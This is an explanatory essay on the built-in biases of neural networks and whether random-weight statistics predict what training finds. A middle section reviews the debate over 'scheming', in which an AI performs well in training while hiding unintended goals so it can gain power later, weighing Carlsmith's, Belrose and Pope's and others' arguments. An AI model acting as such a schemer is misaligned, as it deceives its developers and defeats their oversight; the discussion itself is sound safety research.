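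Li, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *Transformers Are Born Biased*, gave untrained transformers thousands of random sequences and recorded which token each model predicted next. With a vocabulary of about 50,000, an even spread would give each token 0.002 percent of the predictions. In a GPT-2-type model with 1.2 billion parameters, the most frequently predicted token made up between 4 and 10 percent. The bias was usually stronger for longer sequences, and it was stronger in this model than in a smaller one of the same type.

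Li and colleagues trace this to the same kind of convergence that occurs in ordered networks. GPT-2's activation function lets positive sums through and suppresses most negative ones, which gives the signals from different inputs a shared component. Attention then averages over the tokens in a sequence, which makes the signals even more alike. If nearly all inputs produce similar final signals, they will often produce the same prediction.

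With one draw of the random weights, the large model had the same favourite token at all three sequence lengths tested, and with another draw it had a different one. The design therefore makes it likely that an untrained model will have a favourite token, but the random weights determine which one. Chance likewise determined where the first peak of Turing's chemical waves fell.

The effect was also much weaker in a small model built like Meta's LLaMA-2. Its most frequently predicted tokens received only 0.06 to 0.09 percent of the predictions, not far above chance. A difference this large suggests that the effect depends heavily on the model's design, although Li and colleagues describe it as robust across designs.

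Training leaves enough traces of a model's initial preference to identify the random weights it started from. A general preference for simple functions may not survive, however. *Do Deep Networks Forget Initialization?* (2026) treats its survival as a separate question, which cannot be answered by measuring untrained networks.

Simplicity is harder to measure in large trained models. Nobody can list every function such a model might compute, so there is no equivalent of the count for seven inputs. *Noise Stability of Transformer Models* (2026) reports that average sensitivity does not fully explain the behaviour of GPT-2, Gemma and RoBERTa, whose outputs often depend on only a few input tokens. It proposes measuring how stable the output is under random noise instead.

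### Whether the order is free

The bias towards simple functions is free in the sense that nobody selected the random weights in these experiments. But engineers did select the activation function, the connections between layers and the scale of the weights, and changing these can weaken or remove the bias. Kauffman's ensemble had the same problem, since selection may be why real genes have few inputs and canalizing rules.

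The history of neural networks is much better documented than that of genes, but it does not settle whether their bias towards simple functions was selected or was a by-product. Engineers usually explain the success of ReLU, residual connections and layer normalisation by their numerical advantages, such as gradients that neither vanish nor explode. If these components were adopted only for that reason, the bias was a by-product, like the spandrels of St Mark's. *Neural Redshift* suggests instead that they became popular through a collective search for designs that perform well on real data. Real data mostly follow fairly simple patterns, so such a search would have favoured the bias itself, whether or not anyone knew about it.

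The network that adds up waves is some evidence for the second explanation. It can be trained but is useless on new examples, so engineers who cared only about trainability would have had no reason to reject it. In practice, they also test their networks on new examples and drop designs that fail. Engineers have probably selected for both trainability and performance on new examples, and the two kinds of selection are hard to separate because the same components help with both.

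Some researchers explain the success of neural networks by saying that solutions which work well on new examples occupy a large volume of parameter space. *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis* (2026) objects that this puts the explanation in the wrong order. Because the task determines which solutions work well and the network determines how much volume each one occupies, good solutions have large volumes only if the network favours simple functions and the task has a simple answer. The objection is fair and applies equally to claims that a large volume makes some other outcome likely, since the volume itself needs explaining and may change with the design.

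Teney, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Can Transformers Really Do It All?*, ran an experiment similar to the breeding experiment suggested for fly wings, but with small transformers. They replaced the fixed curves in a standard design with adjustable ones and tuned the curves for one task at a time. To keep the curves from suiting only one set of weights, they used the same curves in several models with different random weights and tuned them on examples that were not used to train the weights. Then they froze the curves, drew new random weights and trained again.

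With the new curves, networks learned simple algorithmic tasks like four-digit addition and nested arithmetic two to three times faster, and the results varied less from one random start to the next. But most of these gains did not carry over to other tasks, where many of the new designs did worse than the standard transformer. The gains on English text and computer code were small, but they carried over much better from one dataset to another.

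So selection for a task can build a bias into a network's design even when every new network starts from random weights. The standard transformer was rarely the best design even among its close variants, so the engineers' search had not perfected its bias for any of these tasks. But Teney and colleagues measured how well the networks learned and did not count the functions that random weights produce. Repeating the count of Valle Pérez and colleagues with curves tuned for different tasks would show how far selection on the design had changed P(f).

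## From random weights to trained behaviour: does frequency predict what training finds? 2020 to 2026

Before using a network with random weights, engineers train it, usually by gradient descent, which repeatedly moves the weights a small step in the direction that reduces the error on a set of training examples. So even if we knew P(f) exactly, we still wouldn't know which function a trained network computes.

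The simplest way to connect the two is to assume that training amounts to a random draw with a condition attached. We draw random weights, check whether the network gets every training example right, and draw again if it does not. We then end up with a function f with probability

P(f | data) = P(f) / P(data)

if f fits the training data, and with probability zero if it does not. P(data) is the combined probability of all the functions that fit. Statisticians call this distribution the Bayesian posterior. Anyone who infers what training will produce from how often random weights produce it is assuming that gradient descent behaves roughly like this.

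### When the prior decides

Suppose that functions A and B both fit all the training data, and that random weights compute A about a million (2^20) times as often as B. If training behaves like a random draw from the weights that fit the data, it will also produce A about a million times as often as B. More training examples do not change these odds as long as both functions fit them.

Now suppose that A gets three of the examples wrong. A training run that has to reach zero error cannot end at A, however large A's prior is, even if it has not yet reached B. In evolution, by contrast, a frequent form can take over a population although a fitter one exists, because selection can act only on variants that have arisen. The more common RNA fold did so in the simulations of Schaper and Louis.

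The prior can still favour a function that agrees with A except on those three examples. In the seven-input network that Valle Pérez and colleagues studied, a function has 128 possible inputs, so there are 341,376 ways to choose three exceptions. If each extra bit of description halves a function's probability, A with three exceptions is about three times as likely as B, but A with four is only about a tenth as likely. A network may therefore memorise a few exceptions and keep a simple rule for everything else.

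Language models never reach zero error, because nobody can predict every next word. The posterior is then proportional to P(f) × e^(−L), where L is the total error on the training data. This has the same form as Ω × e^(2NF), the formula for long-run evolution, with the amount of data replacing the population size. If A predicts each word an average of 0.001 bits worse than B, its million-fold advantage in the prior is gone after 20,000 words. The prior therefore matters mainly when functions predict the training data almost equally well.

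### Training a million networks

In *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?* (2020), Mingard, Valle-Pérez and colleagues tested whether training behaves like this. SGD, or stochastic gradient descent, calculates each step from a few examples. For each combination of network, data and training method, they typically trained between 10,000 and a million networks from different random starts, stopping each when it first classified all the training examples correctly. The tasks had two classes each and used images of digits and clothing, film reviews and radar measurements. The team identified a network's function by its answers on a set of test examples and counted how often each set of answers came up.

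Mingard and colleagues estimated the posterior with a Gaussian process, a statistical model that exactly describes random networks with infinitely wide layers. Among functions that fit the training data, the posterior probabilities varied over hundreds of orders of magnitude. Training mostly found functions from the tiny group with the highest probabilities, and within that group it tended to find the more probable functions more often. This held for several network designs and five versions of gradient descent. They concluded that trained networks generalise, or give good answers on new examples, mainly because of the bias that random weights already have.

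This is the best evidence that P(f) predicts the outcome of training. But on a scale of hundreds of orders of magnitude, a close match can hide differences that matter in practice. The researchers did find that the training method had smaller effects. For instance, changing the number of examples per step altered the probabilities, although changing the step size could compensate.

The Gaussian process also leaves out feature learning, in which a real network's hidden nodes come to respond to patterns that are useful for the task. Conditioning an infinitely wide random network on its training data does not change the statistics of its hidden layers. If feature learning changes which functions training tends to find, this calculation will not show it.

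### Guess and check

When the training set is small enough, researchers can draw random weights until a network fits the data, without needing a Gaussian process. Chiang, Ni and colleagues (2023) called this "guess and check" in *Loss Landscapes Are All You Need*. These networks were about as accurate on new examples as networks trained by gradient descent. This supports the volume hypothesis, that good solutions turn up because they occupy more of the space of weights than bad ones.

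The result depends on the network's design. Teney and colleagues report that it also holds with a different measure of error, but not with their network that adds up waves.

The method also quickly requires too much computation as the number of images grows. A network that guessed at random between two classes would label 16 images correctly once in 65,536 tries on average, and 32 images once in 4.3 billion.

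Peleg and Hein (2024), in *Bias of Stochastic Gradient Descent or the Architecture*, repeated the comparison and found that Chiang and colleagues had put gradient descent at a disadvantage by starting it from unusually large weights. Such weights make a network's answers very confident, so as soon as it gets every example right, its measured error is close to zero and training almost stops.

Peleg and Hein produced 2,000 networks by each method, using 16 images of the digits 0 and 7. With the large starting weights, gradient descent averaged 83.6 percent accuracy on new images and guess and check averaged 82.8 percent. With standard starting weights, gradient descent reached 96.3 percent. Guess and check did not improve, because rescaling the weights of these ReLU networks does not change their answers, so its networks made more than four times as many errors as those trained by gradient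 descent.

When Peleg and Hein ran gradient descent from weights that guess and check had found, the networks almost always improved, even though they already fitted every training example. Widening the layers made gradient descent more accurate but barely changed the accuracy of guess and check. Width also did not change the chance that random weights fit the data, so gradient descent must have been finding better solutions in a pool of about the same size. Adding layers, by contrast, made guess and check worse and did not improve gradient descent, which suggests that depth has its effect mainly through the network's design.

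### Does more data close the gap?

Other researchers found more support for the volume hypothesis on larger training sets. Yang and colleagues adapted methods from molecular simulation and estimated that, in many tasks, typical networks with low training error performed at least as well as carefully trained ones.

*Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis* describes experiments between these two extremes. The networks sorted images into ten classes, and each weight was either +1 or −1. An algorithm moved through the possible weights, avoiding levels of accuracy it had already visited often. This let it reach extremely rare networks and estimate how common each level of accuracy was. The table gives the accuracy on new images for the simplest of the three designs, trained on handwritten digits.

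| Training images | Typical random network that fits | Gradient descent |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 28.5% | 58.7% |
| 300 | 66.6% | 83.2% |
| 600 | 75.0% | 88.5% |

The gap shrinks from 30 percentage points to 13.5. It was smaller with 600 images than with 30 in all 12 comparisons of designs, image sets and versions of gradient descent, but in four of them it grew again between 300 and 600. Measured as a ratio of errors, the gap in the table grows. The random network makes 1.7 times as many errors as the trained one with 30 images and 2.2 times as many with 600. So the experiments explain part of the disagreement, but they do not show that the advantage of gradient descent disappears with enough data.

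Feature learning may account for some of that advantage. *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis* cites an earlier experiment in which large training steps led gradient descent to features that combine fewer independent patterns. Random sampling has no step size, so P(f) cannot explain such an effect.

The volume hypothesis also has some mathematical support. In *Deep lifts*, Madhow and Wang (2026) consider a network whose weights are drawn evenly from all those within fixed limits that fit the training data. They prove that it will generalise if a much smaller network could also explain the data and there are enough examples. An enormous number of weight settings make the large network behave like the small one, because the weights that the small network does not need can vary, like the free positions in the ten-bit genotypes.

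The chance of a wrong answer on a new input is at most about wdWD/n, ignoring constants and logarithms, where W and D are the width and depth of the large network, w and d are those of the small one, and n is the number of examples. A network 1,000 nodes wide and 10 layers deep has about 9 million weights. If a network 10 nodes wide and 3 layers deep can explain the data, wdWD is 300,000. The number of examples must be well above 300,000 for the bound to be informative, but it need not be well above 9 million.

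The theorem also covers training sets with some wrong labels, which the network has to memorise as exceptions. But for a network of this width, it gives no useful guarantee once about one label in 1,000 is wrong. Nobody can draw weights this way for a large network, so although the theorem shows that good generalisation does not require a clever training method, it does not show that gradient descent succeeds for the same reason.

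### Counting goals

Similar reasoning appears in a dispute about the goals of future AI systems. *Scheming AIs* (Carlsmith, 2023) examines whether an advanced AI might perform well in training to gain power later, which it calls scheming. An AI with almost any unintended long-term goal may have reason to perform well if it understands that its developers will otherwise change it. An AI that is not scheming needs a fairly specific goal to perform equally well.

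The strict counting argument is that training will probably produce a schemer, other things being equal, because more of the possible goals belong to schemers. Carlsmith puts more weight on a looser version. There seem to be many ways for training to produce a schemer, so this outcome should be given substantial probability unless there is some reason why training would avoid it. Carlsmith estimates about a 25 percent chance that an AI trained with the standard methods of the time would be a schemer, if it pursues goals coherently, understands its situation and is somewhat more capable than humans.

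Belrose and Pope (2024), in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, reply that the same reasoning would prove that neural networks cannot generalise. Their example is a network that learned to add four-digit numbers from 992 problems. There are 100 million possible problems and 19,999 possible answers. A function picked at random from all those that fit the 992 problems would, on average, get about 5,000 of the other 99,999,008 right. Real networks do far better, so training does not choose evenly among functions.

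Ordinary training finds good solutions even though networks can also represent bad ones. Belrose and Pope describe an experiment in which researchers rewarded networks for failing on a separate set of images. These networks fitted the training images almost perfectly but were right less than 53 percent of the time on new ones, where guessing would give 50 percent. Ordinary training gave 98.5 percent.

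Belrose and Pope conclude that we cannot infer the probabilities of possible goals from a list of them without an explanation of how training selects among them. Boolean networks show why, since in the 20-node example only 0.1 percent of the starting states led to 1,024 of the 1,025 attractors. *Counting Arguments in AI Safety* (2026) makes the same point with a puzzle by the mathematician Joseph Bertrand. If we draw a random line across a circle, the chance that it is longer than the side of an equilateral triangle inscribed in the circle is a third, a half or a quarter, depending on how we draw the line.

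The AI safety researcher Evan Hubinger and others defended a corrected argument that weights each possibility by the number of parameter settings that produce it. Simple functions have more settings, so this version correctly predicts that networks generalise, and the comparison with addition does not refute it. But as another participant in the discussion objected, the number of possible goals no longer matters by itself once we weight them this way.

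According to one reply, the weighted argument could still favour schemers. Suppose the goal the developers intend takes 20 bits to specify. A schemer can have nearly any goal, so those 20 bits are free to vary, but it needs k extra bits for the reasoning that leads it to behave well for now. Schemers then occupy 2^(20−k) times as many settings as AIs with the intended goal, which is about 1,000 times as many if k is 10 and about a thousandth as many if k is 30.

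Nobody has measured either number. Carlsmith guesses that the extra reasoning outweighs the savings from a simpler goal, partly because every such AI has to represent concepts like honesty and human values anyway. The example also assumes that an AI stores its goal separately from the rest of its reasoning. Belrose and Pope doubt this. They regard a goal as a way of describing patterns in behaviour, and point out that storing a goal separately would make a network less efficient at its task.

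Langosco and colleagues trained a game-playing program to collect a coin that was always at the right-hand end of the level, and it learned to go right whether or not the coin was there. When they moved the coin in a couple of percent of the training games, the program learned to go for the coin. Going right probably had the larger prior, but it no longer fitted all the training data.

More data of this kind would not rule out a schemer, because a schemer by definition performs well in training. As with functions A and B when both fit all the data, the outcome depends on the prior and on the path that training takes. Carlsmith notes some ways the path could make a schemer less likely. Before an AI understands that it is in training, it has no reason to hide an unintended goal, so training will penalise the goal whenever it lowers performance. Later, the extra reasoning that scheming requires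 may make a schemer perform slightly worse. Carlsmith warns that an argument from the number of goals can go wrong by underestimating such pressures.

In *Counting Arguments and AI*, Gyges compares these arguments to those of creationists, who count the possible proteins or body shapes, find that hardly any would work, and conclude that evolution could not have found them. The comparison is fair to the strict version, which also ignores selection. A critic of *Counting Arguments in AI Safety* argued that almost any reasonable way of weighting goals would make friendly ones rare. This argument has the same weakness, because it only counts ways of weighting. A reply defending the essay gave another example from biology. Of all the DNA sequences that would produce an animal at least as intelligent as a mouse, perhaps only a tiny fraction would give it legs, yet evolution produces legs easily.

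But the objection to counting does not show that scheming is unlikely. Belrose and Pope put the probability at 0.1 percent or less, which requires evidence that training works against scheming. They argue that networks are biased toward functions whose output changes little when the input does, whereas a schemer would have to change its behaviour abruptly on noticing a subtle sign that it could succeed. But a trained language model can reverse its answer because of a single "not" in a question. This bias therefore still allows abrupt changes, and it cannot support a figure as low as 0.1 percent.

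### The volume around a trained network

Scherlis and Belrose later worked on measuring the shares of weight space that such arguments need, in *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random* (2025). They start from a trained network's weights and move in many random directions, stopping in each when the network's outputs differ from the original ones by more than a small set amount. From the distances, they calculate the size of the region around the trained weights. Weighting this region by the distribution used to initialise the weights gives the probability that a random draw would land in it.

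They estimated a probability of one in 10^360,000,000 for Pythia 31M, a small language model with about 31 million weights. Any other model that predicted text equally well might have an equally tiny probability, and only the ratio between the two probabilities would matter, so the estimate does not mean that training was lucky to find Pythia 31M.

The estimate is also probably too low. In a network with n weights, the volume depends on the distances raised to the power n. Suppose n is a million and one direction in 1,000 reaches 1 percent further than the rest. Each of these directions then contributes 1.01^1,000,000, or about 10^4,321, times as much volume as an ordinary one. Together they account for almost all the volume, but a sample of 100 directions will miss them nine times out of ten. Scherlis and Belrose reduced the problem by sampling more often from directions in which the network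 is less sensitive, but they could not tell how close they had come to the true volume.

They also compared an ordinary image classifier with one also trained to fail on a separate set of images. By the end of training, the region around the badly generalising network was smaller, as the volume hypothesis predicts. For much of training it had been larger, probably because the conflicting objectives slowed learning, and the region shrinks as a network learns.

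Scherlis and Belrose nevertheless think training probably does not sample exactly from the Bayesian posterior. Gradient descent moves quickly in directions where the error changes steeply and slowly where it is nearly flat, so the final weights do not spread evenly through a region of good solutions. They find it more plausible that training ends in a given region with probability proportional to that region's volume. Their results are compatible with this but do not test it directly.

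A direct test would measure the share of starting weights from which training reaches each behaviour. This share is the size of the behaviour's basin of attraction, which can differ from the volume around the final weights. Mingard and colleagues measured it for small tasks by training up to a million networks, but doing the same with a large language model would take too much compute. Scherlis and Belrose hope that volume estimates might one day help detect scheming, but that would require knowing how the volume differs between a scheming model and an honest one with the same training performance.

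### Finding out what a feature is for

A structure in a trained network may have no current use. It may be a side effect of training, like the spandrels of St Mark's, or a vestige that was useful only earlier on. In *Interpretability Creationism* (The Gradient, 2023), the language-model researcher Naomi Saphra compares explanations that assume every structure has a use to just-so stories about animals. She recommends examining a model at several stages of training as well as at the end.

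Saphra's own work gives an example of how a network's training history can matter. Saphra and coauthors repeatedly fine-tuned text classifiers, giving already trained models further training with different random choices each time. The classifiers fell into clusters that generalised differently. Earlier stages of training showed that some networks had moved to the better cluster, while others had become more firmly attached to the worse one. From the final networks alone, the researchers could not have told that these others were stuck rather than still learning.

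*The Parable of the Prinia's Egg*, also by Saphra, takes its title from an African bird. Each female's eggs have their own markings, which help her tell them from the eggs that cuckoo finches lay in other birds' nests. European naturalists had assumed that the markings were camouflage. Some of the best evidence against this comes from birds that spread to islands without such parasites, where their descendants gradually lost the intricate markings.

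Saphra applies the same standards to BERT, a language model that learns by filling in missing words. Some of its attention heads, the components that determine which other words each word draws on, specialise in grammar. One, for example, connects a verb with its subject. The model seems to use these heads to handle grammar, and one study found that removing them from a trained model did more damage than removing other heads.

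That experiment is weaker evidence than it appears. A head may have lost its use during training while other parts of the network adapted to its presence, so that removing it disrupts them. Removing a structure after training may also do no harm even though the model could not have learned without it, much as webbing for gliding may have come before wings.

Across 25 versions of BERT trained from different random starts, those with more grammatical attention were no better at grammar or at predicting words. This seemed to suggest that the grammatical heads didn't help, but the versions may have been too similar for a difference to show. Saphra and colleagues followed the training and found that grammatical attention appeared abruptly after about 20,000 steps, while the error fell sharply. The model's score on tests of grammar jumped soon afterwards.

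They then changed the training to encourage grammatical attention, and both the attention and the improvement in grammar came earlier. When they suppressed this attention throughout training, the model remained poor at grammar. This is good evidence that grammatical attention is not just a side effect, and getting that evidence required intervening while the model was still learning.

The same kind of experiment had the opposite result for another structure. Some networks that classify images develop neurons that respond strongly to only one class, such as cats. In Quanta Magazine's *To Understand AI, Watch How It Evolves* (2025), Saphra describes research in which preventing these neurons from forming improved performance, which suggests that the networks did not need them.

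Such a result shows that the network does not need the structure, but not why it formed. To call the structure a by-product, we would have to identify the useful feature it comes with and then try to separate the two through training, as the butterfly breeders did with eyespots. In a small network, we could also compare the trained weights with those found by guess and check. If random weights that fit the data usually contain the structure too, we do not need gradient descent to explain it, although the structure might still be useful.

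The timing of an intervention can change its result. Suppressing grammatical attention throughout training left BERT poor at grammar, but suppressing it only briefly at the beginning improved the model's performance.
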